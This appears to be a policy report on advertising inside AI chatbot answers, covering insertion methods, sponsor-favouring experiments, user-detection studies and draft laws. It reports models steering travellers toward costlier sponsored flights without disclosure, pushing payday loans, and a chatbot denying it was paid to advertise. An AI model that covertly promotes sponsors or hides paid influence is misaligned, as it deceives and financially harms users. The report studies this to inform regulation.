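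A labelled advertisement may still reach the user without its label, since the model can drop the label when it writes the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools attach the label, the advertiser's name and the link's destination as separate data, which the chat program could show to the user whatever the model wrote. They studied only the tools' replies, so their results don't show how many of these advertisements reach people.

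### Which methods are in use

The methods differ in whether the reader can pick out the advertisement and in whether anyone sells it today.

| Method | Can a reader separate the advertisement? | In use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled box after the answer | Yes | Yes, in ChatGPT and Copilot |
| Ready-made advertisement between paragraphs | Yes, if marked | Google places advertisements within AI Overviews; the auction is research |
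| Instruction in the system prompt | No | Open to any operator, but no confirmed case in a large chatbot |
| Rewriting a finished answer | No | Research |
| Auction for a paragraph | No, though the paragraph contains a link | Research |
| Auction for the next word | Only in space set aside for advertising | Research |
| Raising a brand name's probability | No | Research |
| Training on commercial goals | No | Research |
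| Commission on sales | No | Commissions are common; their effect on chatbots is unknown |
| Paid tools | Only if the tool labels it and the model keeps the label | Yes, on a small share of open servers |

The entries marked "research" rely on what companies disclose. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the industry attaches advertisements to answers in fixed slots. Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of advertising in a deployed chatbot, the study of ChatGPT described earlier, and it could not detect unlabelled paid mentions. A company could probably use one of the inseparable methods for some time without being noticed.

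### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Wu and colleagues tested the system prompt because it is the easiest method. They told each model it was the assistant on a flight-booking site and named three sponsoring airlines, chosen at random in each trial. A traveller wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one at $500 to $699. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of traveller and reasoning setting (whether the model reasoned before answering).

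The paper describes the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but it costs more than twice as much at the midpoints of the two price ranges ($1,350 versus $600).

The table shows five of the models. The first column is the share of trials in which the model suggested the sponsored flight. The other columns come from a second experiment, in which the traveller had already asked to book the cheaper airline, and are averages across the conditions in Wu and colleagues' detailed results. The last two columns count only answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

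| Model | Suggested the sponsored flight | Brought it up unasked | Described it more favourably | Did not say it was sponsored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 96% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 2% | 98% |

Claude promoted the sponsor least, but it almost never told the traveller about the sponsorship. Grok promoted the sponsor most and disclosed the sponsorship most often. The prompts neither required nor forbade disclosure, so an operator could probably make it more common by adding one sentence to the prompt. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stops. The models favoured the sponsor through what they mentioned and how they described it.

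Claude's 28% is an average across two modes. With extended thinking it never suggested the sponsored flight to well-off travellers, so it must have done so more than half the time when it answered directly.

On average, the models suggested the sponsored flight to 64.1% of well-off travellers, such as a neurosurgeon, and 48.6% of poorer ones, such as a fast-food worker. Some of this gap may reflect urgency rather than wealth, because the poorer travellers' requests mostly involved family or work emergencies, while the well-off travellers were mostly going on holiday or visiting friends. Wealth clearly affects at least one model's suggestions, though. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of the test that gave GPT-3.5 the traveller's funds and the site's commission. Raising the traveller's funds from $500 to $200,000 raised the share of sponsored suggestions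 from 10–15% to about 90%, while changing the commission from 1% to 20% hardly changed it.

Instructions to protect the customer didn't always help. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most chose the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often chose it more than 90% of the time.

The most harmful recommendations were for payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. The system prompt asked ten models to promote two payday lenders when they believed it necessary for the user's benefit. The users had problems such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders at most 1% of the time, while the other nine models did so at least 60% of the time. Unlike an overpriced kettle, such a loan might meet the AI Act's condition of significant harm.

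In their replication, Maier and colleagues found a rate of 95.8% across ten open models, whose weights anyone can download. But they counted any answer containing certain words, including "payday loan", so an answer warning against payday loans would count as promoting them. They checked 30 answers by hand and estimated the error rate at below 2%. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even with no errors in it, the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

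These experiments show what models do when an operator tells them to favour sponsors, but they give no evidence that any chatbot's operator does so. Newer models have since been released, and they may favour sponsors more or less than the ones tested. The setting was also artificial, since the travellers were invented, nobody bought a ticket, and the model had to choose between two flights. In some conditions the model could give only its suggestion, whereas a real booking assistant would probably show both prices.

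### Asking for a comparison

Maier and colleagues also tested what a user can do about it. Their ten open models suggested the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. The researchers then added one of four short requests to the traveller's message:

| Request | Sponsored flight suggested |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
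| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

Asking for a table cut the rate from 53% to zero on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The table itself may contribute little, despite the paper's title, because the request also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone cut the rate nearly as much. A traveller who cares about price can use either request, but someone asking which kettle is best has no such simple rule to give the model.

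The 46.9% is uncertain because it depends on how another language model classified the flight suggested in each answer. When two other models scored the same answers, the rates were 65% and 71%. An early run by Maier and colleagues produced a rate of 4.7% because the scoring model ran out of space before giving a verdict. The result for the comparison request is more certain, at between 1% and 2% whichever model did the scoring.

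The request also works only if the model has information about the cheaper flight, which the researchers supplied in both studies. If an operator gave its chatbot only sponsored flights, the chatbot could answer the same request with an accurate table that listed only those flights.

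## Do people notice paid messages in a chatbot's answers?

Most people don't notice paid messages in a chatbot's answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes the book-buying experiment mentioned in the previous section. Only 22% of the shoppers whom a chatbot steered towards sponsored books reported any bias. Labelling those books and warning people beforehand lowered the share who chose one from about 61% to about 56%, a drop that could be due to chance. Labels may help people recognise paid mentions, but there is little evidence that they stop those mentions from influencing people.

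### A chatbot that wove in products

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, ran the experiment that people cite most often on this question, and published it in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*. The first section described how their chatbot worked products into its replies. It ran on a website that looked like ChatGPT, and its software chose and personalised each product in three steps:

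1. It assigned the conversation to one of 576 topics, such as tourist destinations.
2. It wrote a profile of the user from their messages, guessing at things like age, occupation, interests and personality, so that the model could personalise the advertising.
3. It picked one of ten products listed for the topic at random, in place of an auction, and kept it until the topic changed.

Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. One person who asked for help with a cover letter got a draft that praised the design tool Canva, so the employer would have received an advertisement written as if by the applicant.

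The 179 participants, all in the United States, thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They spent about half an hour doing writing and planning tasks with a version that showed no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, so there were six groups of about 30 people. The label was a small blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of a reply.

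In the labelled groups, 29 of about 59 people did not notice the link. The best-known result, that 49.15% of people noticed no advertisements even with a label, is broader than the detailed results support. Many of those 29 probably saw the brands, since between 67% and 88% of people in the four advertising groups noticed products or brands. They often took these for ordinary suggestions. With so few people, the true share who would miss such a label could be anywhere from about 36% to 62%.

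People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it more credible and helpful than people who used it without any. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Advertisements did not raise GPT-3.5's ratings, and one participant called it "more of a salesperson".

People rated GPT-4o lower on every measure when its advertisements were labelled than when they were unlabelled. But they still rated the labelled version as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements. Their opinions turned sharply negative later, when the questionnaire began to ask about advertising directly, and they called it manipulative and intrusive.

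At most four people clicked on the label, while about 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising or told it to stop. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A rule requiring chatbots to answer truthfully when asked whether they are paid to advertise would suit how people behave, whatever it required for labels.

The chatbot advertised whenever a product was even remotely relevant, on average nearly eight times per conversation. A commercial operator would probably do it less often, which would make each paid mention harder to spot. Both models are several generations old, and the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o suggests that advertisements are harder to notice in answers from better models.

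### Where readers want the advertisement

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested an advertisement's position and labelling separately from the quality of the answer. They matched each of 258 real conversations with an advertisement and inserted it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They kept the answer the same and changed the advertisement's wording only to fit its surroundings. Twelve students and researchers then compared the versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label, on six questions such as which read more naturally and which they preferred overall, making 18,576 judgments in total.

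The scores below summarise overall preference and add up to one, so 0.25 would mean no particular liking for a position. Ignoring ties, readers would prefer an unlabelled advertisement late in the answer to one at the front about 73% of the time (0.35 / (0.35 + 0.13)).

| Position of the advertisement | Unlabelled | Labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
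| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Readers preferred unlabelled advertisements within the later part of an answer, but preferred labelled ones at the end. Labelled advertisements at the end also scored highest when readers chose which advertisement they would be more likely to click. A labelling rule might therefore lead operators to separate advertisements from answers, as ChatGPT already does, because this would suit both readers and advertisers.

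The judges knew that they were looking at advertisements, so the study measures taste and can't show whether people notice. The twelve judges, all from universities, may also not be typical, but they were more consistent than the eight language models that Ai and colleagues tried as judges. Swapping the order of the two versions changed even the most consistent model's verdict about a quarter of the time. That inconsistency is a reason to give less weight to the studies in the previous section that used language models as simulated shoppers.

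### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Whether people notice matters less if hidden messages don't influence them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with 3,160 American voters, who used a chatbot the researchers had built. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

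Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The margin of error on the first figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the hidden campaign may have had no effect on this question. On a finer scale that combined three questions, its effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's.

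The chatbot with the hidden instruction raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. This rarity explains only a small part of the difference between the effects of the hidden and open persuasion. The researchers estimate that the effect on people who did encounter the hidden arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden remarks were also shorter, with a median of 54 words in a conversation that contained them, against 212 in the open one.

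People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An operator that sold influence this way would do little for its advertisers and annoy some of its users.

### Why shopping is different

A chatbot instructed to promote basic income has to wait until the subject is relevant, but a person who asks which kettle to buy has already raised the subject. Velez and colleagues found a much larger effect when the conversation was already about the promoted topic. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot and, for half of them, secretly instructed it to favour social media. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the hidden campaign on basic income, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

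Timing probably matters too. The hidden campaign seemed to have more effect on people whose conversations in the 24 hours before the final survey gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject (0.099) than on those who had such a conversation within the previous week (0.059). The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive. A shopper can buy within minutes of a recommendation, before its effect fades. Shoppers also often have no firm opinion to overcome, whereas the political chatbot argued against people's existing views.

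A paid mention of a calorie-counting app in a diet plan is closer to the passing remarks about basic income, and an advertiser would probably gain little from one such mention. A paid answer to a direct question about what to buy is more worrying.

### What happens when people choose a product

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) was an early demonstration that used GPT-4 as the shopping assistant. Salvi and colleagues used a more realistic shop, newer models and more people. Their participants, who all regularly read e-books, browsed 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The software randomly picked a fifth of the titles to be sponsored, so those books were no better or worse than the rest.

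The last column below covers the books each person identified as promoted. It shows the share that really were promoted, averaged across all the people, with those who noticed nothing counted as zero.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted what it promoted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
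| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving the shop into a chat and showing sponsored books first had little effect. Almost all of the increase came from telling the model to persuade. The results did not differ significantly between the five models tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

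The instruction to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over neutral descriptions. The label and warning took back 5.7 of those points, or about a sixth. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, so labels might do more than this, but even at the favourable end nearly two thirds of the increase would remain. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the researchers tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one.)

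Sponsors lost far more from secrecy than from openness. When the chatbot had to hide its intentions, the increase shrank by 20.5 points, or about 60%. An advertiser that cared only about sales would therefore choose open, labelled persuasion over the subtle, secret kind, and might be happy with a law that required labels.

The label probably failed because of how the models persuaded people. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. A label shows which book is sponsored, but not that the model has played down the others, and the models did this just as much when labels were shown. Occasionally they even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

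The stakes in this experiment were low. When the researchers offered people their book or one dollar, roughly two thirds took the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40. People are easy to steer between things they don't much want, and nobody spent their own money, so the effect on someone choosing a laptop or a pension could be much smaller. It could also be larger, since a real sponsor would target people likely to be interested.

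People who had been steered kept their books about as often as everyone else, which suggests they didn't feel they had chosen badly. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each version with persuasion, including the labelled one. If the labels had included everything that mattered to people, the explanation should have changed fewer minds in the labelled version.

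Studies of real spending support part of this picture. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised nearly three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The researchers attribute the advantage mainly to how much information AI can supply quickly. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 commercial websites by a company that makes a sales chatbot. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with the chatbot than without it. Some of that gain must come from answering customers' questions, and the shops were selling their own goods, so the trial doesn't measure the effect of a paid mention. But it shows that a chatbot can raise sales after introducing itself as an AI shopping assistant.

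### Could labels do the work of a ban?

The case for labels is that they leave the choice to the user. In the book experiment, labels doubled the rate at which people correctly identified promoted books. The true improvement may be larger, because someone who sees a clear label may not think of it as bias. People who know about a sponsor can also tell the model to ignore it. As the previous section described, asking a model to ignore its sponsors or pick the cheapest suitable flight nearly eliminated sponsored suggestions, but people who don't suspect a sponsor have little reason to ask.

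Labels may also discourage the practice if they make users trust a chatbot less. A 2019 field experiment that Tannenbaum cites found that customers bought over 79.7% less when a sales chatbot revealed at the start that it was a bot. An effect that large would make most advertisers reconsider. But it may not have lasted, since the chatbot in the 2026 trial also identified itself as a bot, and sales were still higher than without a chatbot.

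Familiarity doesn't necessarily teach people to read labels, either. Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation On Search Engine Ad Disclosure*, showed Google results pages to 1,000 German search engine users, and few could reliably tell the ads from the other results. Those ads were separate blocks on a page, which should be easier to label than a sentence in a chatbot's answer. Plain wording worked better than a logo in television experiments and might help in chatbots too.

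The case for a ban is that people can understand a label and still be influenced by the message. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered their trust in the chatbot but not its influence on them. The book experiment also supports this argument. There is thin evidence that a ban would match what people say they want. In a survey of 48 people by Xu and colleagues, 64.6% called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable.

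A ban on paid mentions alone would not affect OpenAI's advertising income, because OpenAI keeps its advertisements outside the answer. This weakens the usual objection to a ban, that advertising pays for free access. The book experiment also suggests that a ban could be even narrower. When the chatbot described sponsored books neutrally, people's choices hardly changed, even if it listed those books first. A rule could let companies pay for a labelled place in a list but not for what the chatbot says about their products or their competitors'.

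On present evidence, labels are adequate for advertisements that are separate from the chatbot's answer, but a poor substitute for a ban on paid persuasion within it. This judgement relies heavily on one experiment with cheap books. A similar experiment in which people spent their own money on something important could change it, especially if labels halved how often people chose sponsored products.

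## How could a law define a forbidden advertisement in a conversation?

The most workable approach would be to define a forbidden advertisement by whether someone paid for the message, and to require paid messages to stay outside the chatbot's answer. This test separates bought recommendations from honest ones better than the alternatives, but it misses a company's promotion of its own products. Utah has restricted advertising inside some chatbot conversations since 2025. Three bills in Congress would add other limits, each with a different definition.

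### Five ways to draw the line

A payment test forbids promoting a product if someone gave money or other value for the promotion. American payola law uses this test to decide what a station must announce. The test leaves honest recommendations alone, because nobody pays for them, but it misses promotion that needs no payment. An advertiser can offer commissions, data or early access to a new model in exchange for a mention, so a law that counted only cash would be easy to evade.

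An aim-or-effect test, like the one in the tobacco treaty, forbids any message whose purpose or likely effect is to promote a product. A regulator applying it doesn't need to find evidence that anyone paid for the message. But any useful answer to "which kettle should I buy?" is likely to promote the kettle it names, so the test would also forbid honest advice.

An audience test forbids advertising to a particular group, usually children. It leaves everyone else unprotected, and the law must still define an advertisement. Quebec's Act defines it by the intention to promote something.

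A technique test forbids a way of influencing people, whatever the product, as the rules against subliminal messages did. For chatbots, the equivalent would ban commercial influence that users can't recognise, such as an unlabelled paid mention. It would still permit open persuasion, which is a large gap, because labels and a warning did little to weaken persuasion in the book-buying experiment.

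A separation test allows advertisements beside or below the answer but not in it. It works only if people can tell where the answer ends, which is fairly easy on a screen but much harder in a spoken conversation, where one voice may deliver both the answer and the advertisements. The test also misses influence that involves no advertisement, such as training a model to earn more revenue.

### Seven cases

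The table applies each test to seven cases, assuming a law bans whatever the test covers. The audience column assumes the law protects minors and uses Quebec's definition of an advertisement. The separation column defines an advertisement by whether it was paid for.

| Case | Payment | Aim or effect | Audience | Technique | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled box under the answer | Banned | Banned | Banned for minors | Allowed | Allowed |
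| Paid brand in a recipe | Banned | Banned | Banned for minors | Banned if unlabelled | Banned |
| Commission on a recommended link | Banned | Banned | Banned for minors | Banned if undisclosed | Banned |
| Chatbot maker's own product | Allowed | Banned | Banned for minors | Unclear | Allowed |
| Shop's own bot praising its goods | Allowed | Banned | Banned for minors | Allowed | Allowed |
| Unpaid mention drawn from marketing text online | Allowed | Probably banned | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
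| Content deal that makes a publisher's brands more visible | Unclear | Probably banned | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The easiest case is the recipe, in which someone asks how to make tomato sauce and the answer names a brand of tinned tomatoes because the brand paid. The tests give more sharply different results for the labelled box. A plain payment test would end ChatGPT's whole advertising business, which is probably more than most legislatures want, while a separation test would allow it.

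The aim-or-effect test bans something in every row, which makes it too broad for chatbots. The tobacco treaty's members can use such a broad test because they want no promotion of tobacco at all and hardly anyone needs an honest recommendation of a cigarette, but people do need honest recommendations of products such as kettles and mortgages. An operator could be liable when its chatbot tells someone that a cheap painkiller works as well as an expensive brand, because that is likely to promote the cheap one. The safest response for operators would be to stop their chatbots from naming products. Even the treaty exempts journalism unless someone paid for the placement, and an ordinary chatbot answer is closer to journalism than to a billboard.

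A narrower definition could consider only the operator's aim, as shown by its system prompt and training instructions. That would cover an instruction to guide customers towards sponsors, but not an answer that happened to help a seller.

A commission is a payment even though the seller pays only after a sale. It is harder to decide whether a law should allow commissions when the model is never given the rate. Even a uniform rate rewards the operator for recommending more expensive products. If every shop pays 5%, the operator earns €2 on a €40 kettle, €1.50 on a €30 kettle, and nothing when the chatbot advises repairing the old one. The model can learn this bias without being given the rate if the operator chooses versions of the chatbot by the revenue they earn. A law that exempted commissions hidden from the model would therefore also need to ban choosing versions that way.

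A law that forbids only paid recommendations would let a chatbot recommend its maker's own products, because nobody pays a company to recommend itself. This matters little when a chatbot describes its own paid plan to someone who asked, but more when its maker also sells phones or office software, as Google and Microsoft do. A legislature could extend the ban to any product in which the operator has a financial interest, but it would then need an exemption for shops that use chatbots to sell their own goods.

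Customers expect a shop's own bot to praise the shop's goods, but they don't necessarily expect a supermarket's bot to recommend one brand of pasta because its manufacturer paid the supermarket. A payment test handles both cases well because it allows the general praise and bans the paid recommendation.

**Marketing text online.** Chatbots learn from web pages that include companies' marketing, and they sometimes repeat it. A company can also pay an agency to write pages that chatbots are likely to quote. The chatbot's operator gets none of that money and may never learn of the payment, so a legislature that wanted to forbid this practice would do better to hold the company and its agency responsible.

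An operator may pay a publisher for the right to use its articles. Suppose a newspaper group would license its archive for $10 million a year, but accepts $8 million if the chatbot links to its papers first. The group has in effect paid $2 million a year for visibility, yet money moves only from the operator to the publisher, and the contract need not mention the discount. A law that defines advertising by payment could cover this deal only if it counted benefits in kind, such as the discount. It would then have to distinguish a promise of prominence from ordinary credit for a source.

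### How an exemption leaks

Britain's newest food advertising rules show how one exemption can weaken a ban. Since 5 January 2026, advertisers may not promote less healthy food and drink on British television before 9 p.m., or in paid online advertising at any hour. The rules cover only advertisements that identify a specific less healthy product, so a burger chain can still show its logo and colours without the burger. If people already associate the chain's name with burgers, it loses little by leaving them out. Formula One's barcode worked in the same way for people who remembered the Marlboro cars.

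The online rule also covers only paid placement, which leaves companies free to post about their food on their own social media accounts.

A chatbot law that restricted only paid recommendations of specific products would have the same loophole, because the chatbot could still praise a sponsor's reliability without naming anything the sponsor sells.

### Laws and bills in North America

In their *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 US states and three proposals in Congress at the end of August 2026. Of the 16 enacted laws in their table, they marked only Utah's with the code for advertising within chatbot conversations.

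Three bills in Congress, a Colorado law and two proposals from advocates also bear on the question. The *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) and the *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (the CHATBOT Act, 2026) are Senate bills about minors. The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) is a House bill that covers users of any age. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law drafted for three American advocacy groups. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, set out its proposal in *Advertising Will Change AI* (2026).

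The last two columns below show what each would do about the paid brand of tinned tomatoes.

| Text | Status | For an adult | For a 15-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | In force since May 2025 | Nearly banned, but only in mental health chatbots | The same |
| People-First Chatbot Bill | Model text, January 2026 | Nearly banned | Nearly banned |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Senate committee approved it in August 2026 | Not covered | Banned if the operator knows the user's age |
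| CHATBOT Act | Senate committee approved it in August 2026 | Not covered | Allowed as a reply to the latest prompt |
| AI Advertising Disclosure Act | Introduced in the House in August 2026 | Allowed with a notice | Allowed with a notice |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Signed in May 2026, duties start in January 2027 | Not covered | Not covered |
| CIPPIC's proposal | Proposal, June 2026 | Banned | Banned |

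#### Utah and the model bill

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) allows a mental health chatbot to advertise a specific product or service in a conversation only if it clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement behind it. The law also bars the supplier from using what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. A paid mention within an answer can hardly comply, because the model writes the whole answer in response to what the person typed. In practice, the law allows a fixed, labelled advertisement that would be the same whatever the person had typed.

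The exceptions are drafted less carefully. A supplier may use a person's messages to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. Read literally, this lets the supplier offer a paid plan when someone sounds desperate, though it is not allowed to adapt the wording to them. The law also permits a chatbot to recommend a specific licensed professional, and that exception contains no rule about payment, so the disclosure rule might not apply to a therapist who paid for referrals. And because the labelling duty applies to a "specific product or service", it might not cover an advertisement that promoted only a brand.

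The scope is narrow. A chatbot counts only if its conversations resemble those with a therapist, and either its supplier presents it as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe that it can. It is debatable whether this includes a general chatbot that people happen to confide in.

Winters and colleagues apply almost the same limits on personalisation to every chatbot. They define an advertisement as paid promotion of a brand, good or service, and they count access to data as payment. The bill would permit advertising but forbid operators from using chat logs to choose it. OpenAI's present system would be illegal because it chooses advertisements partly based on the current conversation.

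Under their definition, if a publisher supplied its articles in return for having its name displayed, the credit line in an answer could count as an advertisement. The chatbot would then break the law by using the person's question to decide which newspaper to cite, which the drafters surely didn't intend.

#### The AI Advertising Disclosure Act

Representative Seth Magaziner introduced this bill on 25 August 2026. His office, in *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), supports it by citing a study in which "almost all" AI models favoured sponsored flights. If that study is the airline experiment described earlier, "almost all" overstates the result, since only 18 of 23 models favoured them more than half the time.

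The bill would apply to operators with more than 50,000 monthly users, and also to AI summaries in search engines. They would have to disclose when an answer:

- mentions a product, service or entity under a commercial arrangement, even if the user didn't ask for a recommendation;
- reflects the influence of such an arrangement on general advice, including through the ranking or omission of a brand;
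- draws on a system prompt, retrieved text or fine-tuning data (examples for further training of a model) that a third party provided or funded under such an arrangement;
- contains an affiliate link or referral code.

This is the most thorough payment test of the group. It covers the recipe because it expressly includes how-to answers. The word "entity" extends it to brand-only promotion, and the reference to omission covers a chatbot that leaves out a sponsor's rivals. The clause on affiliate links applies no matter who earns the commission, so it would cover links that an outside tool inserted without the operator's knowledge. That seems fair, because an operator can check its answers for referral codes more easily than for hidden influence.

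The bill's weak point is its definition of a commercial arrangement as any exchange of money, data, preferential access or other value "that influences the content of an AI-generated response". The bill doesn't specify who must be party to the exchange. If a kettle maker paid an agency to write web pages and a chatbot's general advice drew on them, the second trigger, read literally, would require the operator to disclose a contract it didn't know about.

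The third trigger is even broader. AI companies buy fine-tuning data from contractors, and that data influences everything the model writes. Under a literal reading, nearly every answer from such a model would need a notice, so users couldn't tell from the notices which answers a sponsor had paid for.

The drafters could fix most of this by using the bill's own term "sponsored content" in the disclosure clause, since the bill defines it as requiring an arrangement between the operator and a third party. They would also need to require that the third party have an interest in the product the answer mentions, which would exclude ordinary data contractors. The FTC, which would have 180 days to write regulations, might also narrow the clause, but it is safer for Congress to do so.

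Even if the bill were better worded, operators could still sell paid mentions as long as they disclosed them. The bill forbids presenting sponsored content as the product of the AI's own reasoning, but a notice would presumably satisfy that condition. It therefore covers paid mentions much better than it restricts them. A company promoting its own products would not even need a notice, because it makes no exchange with anyone.

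#### The two Senate bills on minors

Senator Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act on 25 March. The August version would prohibit an operator or developer that knows a user is under 18 from configuring a chatbot to advertise to that user. It would also prohibit recommendations whose "weight or credibility" is materially affected by a financial connection with the seller.

The second prohibition may cover any recommendation that the user would trust less after learning of the connection, which includes every secret commission. Or it may cover only recommendations that the connection actually changed, which requires proof that the chatbot would otherwise have said something else. Magaziner's bill avoids part of this problem by treating an affiliate link as enough by itself.

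The Youth AI Privacy Act doesn't define "advertise". If a 17-year-old asks a sports shop's bot which running shoes to buy, a strict regulator could call the answer advertising. The shop might reply that its bot isn't a chatbot under the act because it doesn't simulate "interpersonal interaction", but that is a weak basis for deciding whether the bot may recommend shoes.

The CHATBOT Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced with three colleagues on 28 April, takes nearly the opposite approach. The April text bans only advertising targeted with a minor's personal data, and it exempts advertising that responds to the user's most recent prompt. A chatbot could therefore recommend a sponsor's trainers to a 15-year-old who had just asked about trainers, which is probably when a paid mention is most persuasive.

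The bill's definitions narrow its reach further. They sensibly exclude chatbots limited to customer service, such as a shop's. But they also include only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, so an assistant built into a social network might not be covered. A "user" is someone who has registered an account, so the bill wouldn't protect a child who used ChatGPT without logging in.

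The Senate Commerce Committee amended both bills and then approved them by voice vote on 5 August, according to its announcement, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026). The advertising clause in Markey's bill stayed the same between the March version and the August substitute, to which the committee added four more amendments. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, reports that the changes removed the private right of action, which would have let parents sue.

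On the same day, the committee approved both a ban on advertising to minors and a bill that expressly allows such advertising. If Congress passed both with their advertising clauses unchanged, the ban would probably prevail, because the CHATBOT Act's permission is an exception only to that act's own prohibition. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the House has already passed a rival package of online safety bills.

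#### Colorado

Colorado's law shows how a list of "advertising" rules can mislead. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill concerning requirements for an operator of a conversational artificial intelligence service* (2026) classifies it under fair marketing and advertising practice. But according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the relevant clause prohibits operators from advertising or representing their AI as a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer. The clause restricts how a company markets its chatbot, not what the chatbot promotes. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), lists duties on age estimates, emotional dependence and suicide protocols, but no limit on advertisements in conversations.

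A Senate committee's amendment (2026) addressed business software by exempting features inside another app or website if they don't simulate emotional companionship and aren't part of a social media platform. A similar exemption would suit an advertising law because it would spare most shops' bots, but it would also have to require that no outside brand pays for the recommendations.

#### CIPPIC's hard separation

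CIPPIC models its proposal on net neutrality, the principle that a network operator shouldn't favour some traffic for commercial reasons. The proposal would require "architectural separation" between the system that writes answers and the system that handles advertising, with independent audits to check that separation. It would also require public archives of advertisements and allow personalised advertising only to users who opt in.

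According to published accounts of its system, OpenAI already keeps advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers. The audits and the opt-in would be the main new burdens on the company, because ChatGPT's advertising has drawn on people's past chats as well as the current one. Google might have to change more, because it places some advertisements within its AI summaries. Much would depend on whether a law required separate software or a visible gap on the screen, since a company can have one without the other.

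A separation rule is harder to apply when no distinct advertising system exists, for example if an operator trained its answering model to earn commissions. CIPPIC's second rule, which it calls prompt neutrality, addresses this case but prohibits only *undisclosed* commercial influence. An operator could therefore argue that a general notice about commissions was enough. Deleting "undisclosed" would remove that argument.

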